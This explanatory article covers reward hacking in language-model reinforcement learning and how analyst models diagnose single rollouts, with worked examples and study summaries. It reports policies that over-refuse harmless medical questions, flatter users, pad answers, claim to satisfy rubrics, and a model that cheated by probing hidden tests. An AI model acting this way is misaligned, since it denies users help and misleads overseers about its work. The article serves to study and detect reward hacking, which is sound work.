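# Diagnosing reward hacking by having a language model read individual outputs

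## Rollouts, rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, use it late in training, when the model can already write fluently, to make its answers more useful and safer. The score is only a proxy for usefulness and safety, so a model can learn to score well by refusing whatever sounds risky, flattering the user, or writing more. Researchers call this reward hacking. One way to catch it is to have a second language model, the analyst, read outputs one at a time and report, with quotations, whether each earned its score in the way the developers intended.

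### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy, and each output it produces for a prompt is a rollout. For a model that uses tools, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run by the company DeepSeek in which the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each at every step, producing 512 rollouts. The 16 answers to a question differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. Each rollout received a single number, the scalar reward.

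DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a further model, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of the group instead, and compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

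If four rollouts score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update then changes the policy's parameters to make the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. To keep the shift small, training caps how much a single update can change an output's probability and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts.

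In the basic version of GRPO, every word of a rollout gets the same advantage, whichever part of the text determined the score. The advantage depends only on how that score compares with the others in the group. If the answer that scored 8 was longer than the two that scored 6 but no better, the update still makes long answers more probable. If all four answers have the same padding and score 8, every advantage is zero and the update does nothing to remove the padding.

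### Where the number comes from

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns one number. Developers give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a judge preferred, and train it to give the preferred one the higher number. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards determines the probability that a judge will prefer one answer to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judges are people, but a language model can also be the judge. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough verdict. It also made the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score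 answers by their length.

A rubric makes the scoring standard explicit as a list of written criteria, usually with weights. A language model reads a rollout against the rubric and returns a score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A rubric for a medical question might give three points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, two for the right dose and one for plain language. Anyone can read and edit a line of a rubric, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model. Rubrics therefore suit essays, advice and other work with no single right answer, though their wording and layout can change the scores.

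When a task has a right answer, an automatic verifier can check the policy's output. It compares the final result of a maths problem with the known solution, or compiles the policy's code and runs it against a set of tests. DeepSeek used only rule-based checks like these for reasoning tasks, because it had found reward models susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. It did use reward models for general questions, but in the second stage of training for R1 it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that if a verifier checks only the final answer, the policy can guess and make up the reasoning.

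### Reward hacking

All of these numbers are proxy rewards, computable stand-ins for a quality that the designers want but no one can compute. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve that quality, or that harm it. The problem is older than language models. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

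*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It defines a true reward and a proxy reward as *hackable* over a set of policies that training might reach if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise the two rewards are *unhackable*, and a switch within the set that raises the average proxy reward never lowers the average true reward.

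Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and 2. The rewards are hackable because they rank the two robots in opposite orders. If the proxy also gives a point for the bedroom, the rewards become unhackable, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

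A simplified reward can therefore be safe, but it seldom is. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so ranks all outcomes equally. Language models choose their words by probability, so the result, read strictly, leaves little hope of an unhackable reward for them. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable if optimisation could make things worse, and makes no assumption about the path that training takes.

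Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more forgiving test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It uses a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, as average speed and short commutes are in ordinary traffic. A policy is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

Both definitions concern averages over everything a policy does, so no single rollout can meet either of them. An analyst reading one rollout needs a looser criterion, whether the output earned reward through a feature the designers did not want (a *shortcut*). Determining whether the policy as a whole is getting worse takes many rollouts.

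### The over-optimisation result

Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using the gold model only to measure the results. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

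The curves were regular enough to fit with short formulas. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

and for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy stays as it is and the reward model picks the best of *n* outputs,

R(d) = d (α − β d).

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

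Bigger reward models and more preference data both helped. A KL penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given distance and worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the fall. In the simple case, where the proxy is the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, it could not, because selecting on the proxy still raises the true reward, though by less than the proxy score rises. A fall therefore suggests a more systematic error, such as consistently scoring one kind of output too high.

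Two later papers extend this result. Rafailov and colleagues found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, how the achievable gain depends on preference data. It grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Adding data therefore helps slowly, since ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In all three studies, a model supplied the "true" quality in place of people. Developers in an ordinary training run have no gold curve, and even a gold curve would not show which behaviour was responsible.

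### Over-refusal and sycophancy

Two behaviours often come up as candidates for reward hacking. The first is *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request or hedging the answer until it is useless. For example, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the policy replies that it cannot discuss hazardous chemicals and recommends consulting a professional.

A refusal can earn more reward than a useful answer. Suppose the rubric gives six points for avoiding dangerous content and four for answering the question, and the scorer counts any mention of toxic gas as dangerous. A refusal gets 6 and a useful answer that mentions toxic gas gets 4, so GRPO makes refusals more likely.

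*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or useful criticism. For example, a user says they are proud of a business plan that counts the same income twice, and the policy praises the careful figures without mentioning the mistake. A reward model could favour such an answer if the judges who labelled its training data tended to prefer praise. Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with verbosity, excessive politeness and formatting tricks as surface features that correlate with high scores without improving the answer.

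*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026), which describes a system that revises rubrics during training, gives over-refusal and sycophancy as its two examples of reward hacking. Neither is necessarily reward hacking. A policy may have refused too much before reinforcement learning began, and may continue to do so even though the reward penalises it. Over-refusal and sycophancy count as reward hacking only if the reward favours them, so an analyst has to look at the rubric or the reward as well as the text.

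### Scorer, monitor and analyst

Language models can do several jobs around a training run. These jobs are easy to mix up because each involves reading a rollout and judging it, but their outputs differ. For the refusal about household cleaners, the scorer returns the number 6. A monitor watches for a known kind of trouble and returns a flag, here "probable over-refusal". The analyst returns an explanation with evidence. It reports that the policy refused a harmless safety question, quotes the refusal, and notes that the rubric gives a higher score for silence about chemicals than for an answer.

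The outputs are also used differently. The scorer's number goes directly into the update and shapes the policy. A flag may stop the run or send the rollout to a person. The analyst's report need not change the reward, and it has an effect only if a person or another program acts on it. The same model can do more than one of these jobs. Wu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both to score rollouts and to analyse them.

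### From reading samples to automatic diagnosis

The analyst takes over a job that researchers have long done by hand. A table of scores would not have shown that the boat was going round in circles; somebody had to watch it. For language models, researchers read samples instead. DeepSeek's researchers noticed this way that their policy mixed languages, often English and Chinese, within a single chain of reasoning. They added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance to get text that people could follow.

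People can read only a small part of a run, however. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million outputs. Some were tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about ten years without a break.

Models that write critiques took over part of the reading. In Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), a model criticises outputs using written principles, and the result feeds into training as preferences or scores. Shan and Shao note that free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a numerical reward. This matters much less for an analyst, which does not need to produce a number. AMARIS goes further than occasional critique. Its analyst diagnoses individual rollouts throughout training, and a memory stores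 the reports for later revisions of the rubric.

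## What a single score hides

Reading outputs one at a time takes far longer than plotting the average reward, so it is worth doing only if the average misses something. A rising average can hide a worse policy in two ways. The scores may all be correct, but gains on some prompts outweigh losses on others. Or the scorer may give bad outputs high scores. Splitting the average by type of prompt can reveal the losses but not the wrong scores, because those make the average for each type wrong too.

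### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a chat assistant and tracks its progress on 100 prompts, with rewards between 0 and 1. Eighty prompts are ordinary requests. Ten are harmful, such as a request for help poisoning someone, and the assistant should refuse them. The last ten sound alarming but are harmless, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The assistant should answer these.

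| Prompts | Number | Mean reward at the start | After training | After training, if the scorer rewards needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Harmful | 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmless but alarming | 10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| All | 100 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.708 |

Each group counts in proportion to its size, so the overall mean after training is 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.668. The policy has learned to refuse harmful requests, but it has also started refusing the alarming ones. The scorer correctly marks those refusals down, and the mean for the alarming group falls by 0.35. Because this group is a tenth of the prompts, the fall lowers the overall mean by only 0.035, while the other two groups raise it by 0.103. Even if the policy had scored zero on all ten alarming prompts, the overall mean would have risen to 0.623.

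Training produces this over-refusal even though the scorer penalises it. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the update works against refusals on prompts that merely sound harmful. But the same parameters produce every answer, so when training strengthens refusal on harmful requests, the habit can spread to these prompts. The reward does not favour over-refusal, so it is a side effect of training and not reward hacking.

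A breakdown by group reveals the problem if the developer has chosen the right groups. If the developer had grouped the harmful and alarming prompts together as "sensitive", that group's mean would have risen from 0.60 to 0.70. The mix of prompts also affects the overall mean. With 60 ordinary prompts and 30 alarming ones, the same changes would have lowered it from 0.64 to 0.626.

Now suppose the scorer wrongly gives needless refusals high scores. The policy gives the same answers as before, but the last group scores 0.85 instead of 0.45 and the overall mean rises to 0.708. Every group seems to have improved. A finer breakdown would not reveal the problem, because the individual refusals also have high scores. The update directly favours refusals on these prompts, which makes this reward hacking. To find the fault, somebody has to read one of the ten outputs and see that a refusal of a harmless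 question received a high score.

Researchers have reported similar behaviour in real systems. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious replies among its examples of hacking in general dialogue. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, policies exploited an asymmetry in the reward by refusing benign or ambiguous inputs.

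### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score from a language-model judge as a sum:

score = true quality + bias term + noise

True quality is how well the output does what the designers want. The bias term covers whatever else systematically moves the score, such as length, flattery or claims of correctness. Noise is random error in the scoring. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias term while average true quality stays flat or falls. With E for the average over outputs and *t* for time in training, the condition is

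dE[bias]/dt > 0 and dE[quality]/dt ≤ 0.

A policy that becomes slightly more accurate and much more flattering does not meet this strict condition, even though much of its extra reward comes from flattery.

In the invented example, answers to the alarming prompts start with a true quality of 0.80, and the scorer has no bias. After training, their true quality is 0.45, but the scorer's bias adds 0.40, for a score of 0.85. Quality has fallen by 0.35, while the score has risen by 0.05. The score would have risen by the same amount if the answers had improved from 0.80 to 0.85.

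A score combines the output's quality, the scorer's bias and random error, and a reader can't separate the three from the score alone. If the scorer reads the same output many times and the scores are averaged, the random errors tend to cancel, but the bias remains. Tracking the score through training doesn't separate quality from bias either, because a rise could come entirely from better answers or entirely from a larger bias.

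A second scorer provides new information only if its biases differ from the first scorer's. Subtracting one score from the other removes the true quality and leaves the difference between the two biases, plus noise. If both scorers favour long answers to the same degree, that bias cancels out and goes unnoticed.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe this difficulty as compression. A scorer reduces many features of an output to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. In their example, a flawed scorer rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. They call true reward minus proxy reward the *proxy gap*, which is the bias and the noise in the sum above with their signs reversed.

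Developers usually also plot the KL divergence, but distance from the reference model does not show whether the policy has improved. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that quality can fall while the reward rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit, so the standard charts give no warning. To separate the terms, a researcher needs something besides the score, such as the text of the outputs or a more trustworthy measure of quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues solve the problem for experiments with CHERRL, a test environment where they add a known bias to a judge and can therefore measure it.

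### Scores that rose as answers got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with the usual weighted-sum rubric reward, then tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The model's score on the detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score that training tries to raise, increased from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had written and which training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge model applied both sets, so the difference came from the criteria. Two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the model's answers from before this training, in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

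The outputs show what went wrong. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as many points as the right decision about urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

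The researchers measured this incentive without any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A policy could therefore drop the key recommendation, add a medical term, and still earn a higher reward.

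Three things limit what the fall shows. Language models, not the physicians, applied the physicians' criteria. The untrained model did well on those criteria partly by giving conservative answers that left out most of what the detailed rubrics required. In a repeat of the experiment with writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policies.

A weighted sum of criteria also averages, but within a single output, and it can hide a fall in one criterion even when each is scored correctly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090,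 because the policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers.

The effect also appeared in tests. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with fixed weights raised its average of accuracy, format and length scores on three mathematics benchmarks from 46.0 to 75.4, but lowered its accuracy from 55.9% to 37.5%. A version trained with weights that shifted towards neglected rewards was 60.7% accurate but averaged only 66.8. Choosing between the two trained models by their averages would therefore have meant picking the less accurate one. Fixed weights did improve the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, so the effect depends on the model.

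Plotting the three rewards separately would have been enough to catch the mathematics failure, but not the medical one, because no criterion in the training rubric penalised burying the advice.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that earned credit by claiming to have met the rubric. The paper compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions. One trains the model on answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. The other uses on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on its own outputs. The resulting policies scored 0.830 and 0.894, a seemingly modest difference.

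At step 600, however, a keyword search found that 75.2% of the first policy's outputs and 1.7% of the second's referred to the rubric or made statements about the answer's own correctness and structure. When the same judge regraded those outputs with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the first policy's overall score dropped to 0.404 and the second's to 0.889. More than half of the first policy's score had depended on the judge accepting its claims about its own work. A keyword search is easy to run, but someone first has to know which phrases to look for.

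### "When RLHF Fails"

A comparison with a better measure revealed each of these failures. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) examines how much such a comparison can still reveal when researchers use averages. It reanalyses stored results from small training runs, with policies about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations published by Anthropic. Most runs used PPO with KL penalties of various strengths, and the "aggressive" ones had no penalty. Some used uncertainty-penalised PPO, which lowers the reward when the reward model's estimates vary. Others used DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, or supervised training only.

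Two outside judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated each reply once for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana then compared successive checkpoints (saved versions) of each policy. Averaging over all prompts gave 31 transitions from one checkpoint to the next, and comparing each of 64 prompts separately gave 1,920. He sorted the transitions by whether the learned reward and the Claude judge's score had gone up or down.

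| Class | Learned reward | Claude judge | Single prompts (of 1,920) | Averages (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 100 | 7 |
| Reward hacking | up | down | 127 | 4 |
| Optimization collapse | down | down | 99 | 5 |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 122 | 6 |
| Conservative stagnation | unchanged | unchanged | 748 | 0 |
| Mixed or ambiguous | only one of the two changes | only one of the two changes | 724 | 9 |

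A transition can also be labeled *evaluator gaming*, in addition to its class, if the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions. This label applied to 75 of the single-prompt transitions and 14 of the averaged ones.

Reward hacking was most common in aggressive PPO, where it occurred in 37 of 256 single-prompt transitions (14.5%). The rate was about 11% with the uncertainty penalty, but the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero. DPO and supervised training had no cases.

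In 3 of the 12 training settings, the averages showed no reward hacking, but some individual prompts did. Two of these settings were PPO runs, one with 19 cases in 256 and the other with 12 in 128. The third had only one case in 128. Averages also hid cases in other settings. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, the average learned reward fell and the average judge score rose, which is the opposite of reward hacking, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the learned reward rose and the judge's score fell.

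In one of Abahana's examples, a question about tax software, the earlier reply named real products and the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward went up, while the judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

Conservative stagnation disappeared from the averages because Abahana counted almost any change as movement, and an average over 64 prompts nearly always moves a little. The same sensitivity can cause false alarms. In one PPO setting, an averaged transition counted as reward hacking although only one of the setting's 128 single-prompt transitions did. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.1, all four averaged cases of reward hacking disappeared, but 105 of the 127 single-prompt cases remained.

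Some of those 127 cases are probably noise too. In 448 single-prompt transitions, both the learned reward and the Claude judge's score changed. If the two had moved up or down at random, each of the four combinations would have had about 112 cases, which is close to the actual counts of 100, 127, 99 and 122. The settings also differ less when we count only transitions in which both scores changed. In the five settings with more than a dozen such transitions, 27% to 34% were reward hacking, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Aggressive PPO may stand out largely because it changed more of the policy's answers. The study shows convincingly that averages can hide falls on particular prompts, but it is weak evidence of how often reward hacking happens.

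The judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 45% of the averaged transitions but only 3.9% of the single-prompt ones. Most of the disagreement on averages came from shifts of a fraction of a point. On single prompts, disagreement was most frequent in proxy under-alignment (17.2%), stable alignment (15.0%) and reward hacking (11.8%).

The choice of judge affects the classes themselves. In 15 of the 127 cases of reward hacking, the GPT judge's score rose, so they would have counted as stable alignment if Abahana had used that judge for the classification. Another 15 would have changed from stable alignment to reward hacking. For a prompt asking for a private address, the Claude judge lowered its score from 5.5 to 2 while the GPT judge raised its score from 1 to 3. Both judges had instructions to return only a single number, so nobody can tell whether they disagreed about privacy, about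 coherence or by chance. Abahana had no human ratings to settle the matter.

Abahana also tested whether data from the earlier checkpoint could predict reward hacking in the next. A simple statistical model predicted 79% of the cases, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. A high earlier score from the Claude judge carried the most weight in the model. Chance could partly explain that, since a score that is high by luck tends to be lower the next time. He recommends using the warnings to choose which prompts should get more judging or human review.

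### Three measurements of one model

Scores can also mislead when a model is tested after training. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon* (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

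GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate.

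The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts. Its standard practice is to count them as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks.

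METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other OpenAI benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR could have calculated the figure of more than 270 hours from pass marks alone. It had to know how the model passed each task to calculate the other two figures. Any cheating METR missed still counts as a success in all three.

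## How a language model diagnoses one rollout

Checking how a model earned its scores, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would require reading hundreds of outputs at every training step. AMARIS uses a language model to do this reading and analyse each rollout separately. Wu and colleagues publish the instructions and the report form, so readers can follow the method in detail.

### What the analyst receives

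Wu and colleagues write the analysis as a function of four inputs:

a = A(x, y, G, z)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the policy's output, *G* is the current rubric with its weights, and *z* is the remaining context. That context consists of the overall training goal, the current step, the total number of steps, the policy's size, and extra material such as a reference answer. The result, *a*, is the report.

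The scorer sees much of the same material as the analyst, but its instructions leave out the training goal, and it only marks each criterion as met or not met, with a brief reason. The analyst also has to consider whether the criteria encourage the wrong behaviour. GPT-OSS-120B does both jobs by default, so the difference comes from the instructions.

The analyst does not see the score. It can estimate the reward by adding the weights of the criteria the output seems to meet, but it cannot see which criteria the scorer marked as met. A high score therefore cannot lead the analyst to judge a bad answer good. But scoring mistakes are hard to detect, because nothing in the four inputs would show that the scorer gave points for a criterion the output plainly fails.

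### The report form

The analyst fills in a form in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so programs can sort and count the reports. The form starts with a yes-or-no answer on whether the behaviour is normal, then a summary of one or two sentences. The remaining five parts each guard against a different mistake.

| Part | What the analyst enters | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Detected or not; confidence (none, low, medium or high); indicators with evidence; an explanation | Making accusations that nobody can check |
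| Stage of training | As expected, under-performing or exceeding expectations, with a reason | Confusing inability with a shortcut |
| Rubric | The behaviour, the flaw that may have encouraged it, a suggested change | Blaming the policy for what the reward favours |
| What to train next | A capability or behaviour to prioritise | Continuing to reward what the policy has already mastered |
| Other observations | Anything else, such as a formatting quirk or a safety concern | Forcing new behaviour into an old category |

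In the part on reward hacking, an indicator is a short label such as "length gaming", and the evidence is a quotation from the output or a description of something in it. In the explanation, the analyst has to argue from the rubric why the behaviour is or is not reward hacking. For example, a ten-paragraph answer isn't a hack if no criterion favours length. Without the explanation, the analyst could just match the output to a list of symptoms.

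Quotations make a report easier to check because a program can search the rollout for the quoted words. This search would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one that the analyst has misread. A human or another model has to check descriptions such as "repeats the same advice".

Wu and colleagues tell the analyst to state its findings as probabilities, for example "high confidence of hacking", unless the case is obvious. This keeps another program that reads the report from treating a weak suspicion as fact. But the form records confidence only in words, not numbers, so nobody can say how often a "high" should be right. The detection field also allows only yes or no, which forces a decision even when confidence is low.

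The analyst is also instructed to use only the supplied data. This discourages claims that one rollout can't support, such as that the policy has refused more often since step 100. The analyst still has to use general knowledge, for instance to recognise that a question about medicine is harmless. When there is no reference answer, it can check facts only against that knowledge.

The part on the rubric can reveal problems that a check of correctness alone would miss. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the policy had to choose which process a drug disrupts first when it inhibits DNA gyrase, a bacterial enzyme. It correctly chose DNA replication, but it supported the choice with general remarks about bacteria and hedged with "probably". The rubric gave 1 point for the right option, 0.75 for two relevant facts, 0.5 for stating the answer explicitly and 0.4 for acknowledging uncertainty. Wu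 and colleagues report that the answer met all four criteria, which gives it the maximum of 2.65 points. An answer that explained the mechanism with confidence could have lost 0.4 points for not hedging.

The part on what to train next covers a policy that has stopped improving because the rubric is too easy. In another case, the prompt asked for exactly three short bullet points on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy wrote three that met the format, but all made roughly the same point, that public-key cryptography keeps things safe. A policy can produce a result like this without taking a shortcut, because it has met the criteria and they give it little reason to do better.

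One weakness of the form is that the field for detection comes before the evidence. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the analyst may give a verdict first and then find evidence to support it. Models that can reason before answering, such as GPT-OSS-120B, have a chance to weigh the evidence first. The form also has questions about flaws in the rubric and room for improvement for every rollout, so the analyst will usually find some. Wu and colleagues consider a single report too specific to one rollout to justify changing the rubric, so they first have another model summarise the reports in each batch.

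### A refusal run through the form

In this invented example, a user takes one tablet of cetirizine, a common hay fever medicine, every morning and asks whether they can take it in the evening instead. The reference answer is yes, with no more than one tablet a day. The policy replies, "I can't advise on changes to how you take your medication. Please speak to your doctor or pharmacist." The scorer reads the rubric literally. For comparison, the last column shows the marks for a useful answer that approves the change and suggests asking a pharmacist if in doubt.

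| Criterion | Points available | Refusal | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not tell the user to change how they take a medicine | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends a doctor or pharmacist in case of doubt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers the question correctly | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Training receives only the 6. The table below sets it beside a report that an analyst might write.

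| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| **Scalar reward** | **6 out of 8** |
| Normal behaviour? | No. The policy declined a routine question about a common medicine. |
| Stage of training | Under-performing. A model with 7 billion parameters should be able to answer this at step 120 of 400. |
| Reward hacking | Detected, medium confidence |
| Indicator | Safety over-refusal |
| Evidence | "I can't advise on changes to how you take your medication." |
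| Explanation | The refusal probably earns 6 points without giving any information. A useful answer loses 3 points for approving a change of time and can reach only 5. |
| Flaw in the rubric | The safety criterion covers harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. |
| Suggested change | Limit the criterion to changes that go against the label or need a doctor's judgement. |
| What to train next | Telling routine questions about medicines from risky ones |
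| Other observations | The refusal mentions no risk specific to this medicine. |

A good answer could also score 6. For a question about what a medicine is for, a correct, plainly worded reply that left out the referral would earn 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The report distinguishes the two cases. It also includes the claim that no answer approving the change can outscore the refusal under this rubric, which anyone can verify by adding up the points.

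Medium confidence is about right, because the analyst inferred the marks, and a more sensible scorer might have accepted the useful answer under the safety criterion and given it all 8 points. The policy may also have refused such questions before training began. The report shows that the rubric, read literally, favours this refusal, but one rollout isn't enough to tell whether the rubric caused it.

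Wu and colleagues describe a similar case. The user had missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asked whether to double the next one. The policy refused to advise and referred the user to a doctor or pharmacist. The rubric had five criteria worth 4 points in total. Wu and colleagues think the refusal probably earned the points for avoiding definite dose changes (1), recommending a professional (0.75) and using cautious language (0.5). It failed the criterion on practical next steps (0.75). If it also earned the point for avoiding harmful advice, it scored 3.25.

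The standard advice is not to double the dose. An answer that gave this advice with suitable caution and a referral would score 4 if the scorer accepted it under the criterion on changes of dose, and 3 if the scorer counted it as a definite instruction. Whether the rubric favoured the refusal therefore depended on how the scorer read that one criterion, and the analyst in AMARIS can't see how the scorer read it.

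### Letter and intent

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower check and gives its analyst more information. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a scorer marks each criterion 0 or 1. The analyst, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, examines only the highest-scoring answer. It receives a list of the criteria that the scorer marked as satisfied, a list of those it did not, and an *anchor*, which is a good answer to the same prompt that GPT-4.1 wrote before training began.

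Only the satisfied criteria matter for detecting hacks, because an answer can't exploit a criterion it got no credit for. For each satisfied criterion, the analyst decides whether the answer satisfies it in substantially the same way as the anchor, or satisfies its wording but violates its intent. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and a criterion required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote a Python program, which is also a script. The analyst caught the hack by comparing the program with the anchor, which was written for a broadcaster.

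Li and colleagues also list differences that don't count as hacks: a longer or shorter answer, a different style or structure, and lower quality that fails the criteria without gaming them. These exclusions are needed because GPT-4.1 is much stronger than the policy, which has about 7 billion parameters. An analyst comparing their answers will nearly always find the policy's worse, and without the exclusions it might call every weakness a hack. Length is excluded only as a difference by itself, so the analyst can still object to paragraphs in which the policy praises its own work.

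The anchor seems to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues had two stronger models audit the analyst's decisions, and both agreed with 95.2% of the decisions made with an anchor but only 65.3% of those made without one. The anchor gives the analyst an example of what honestly meeting the criterion looks like, which is hard to infer from a single line of a rubric.

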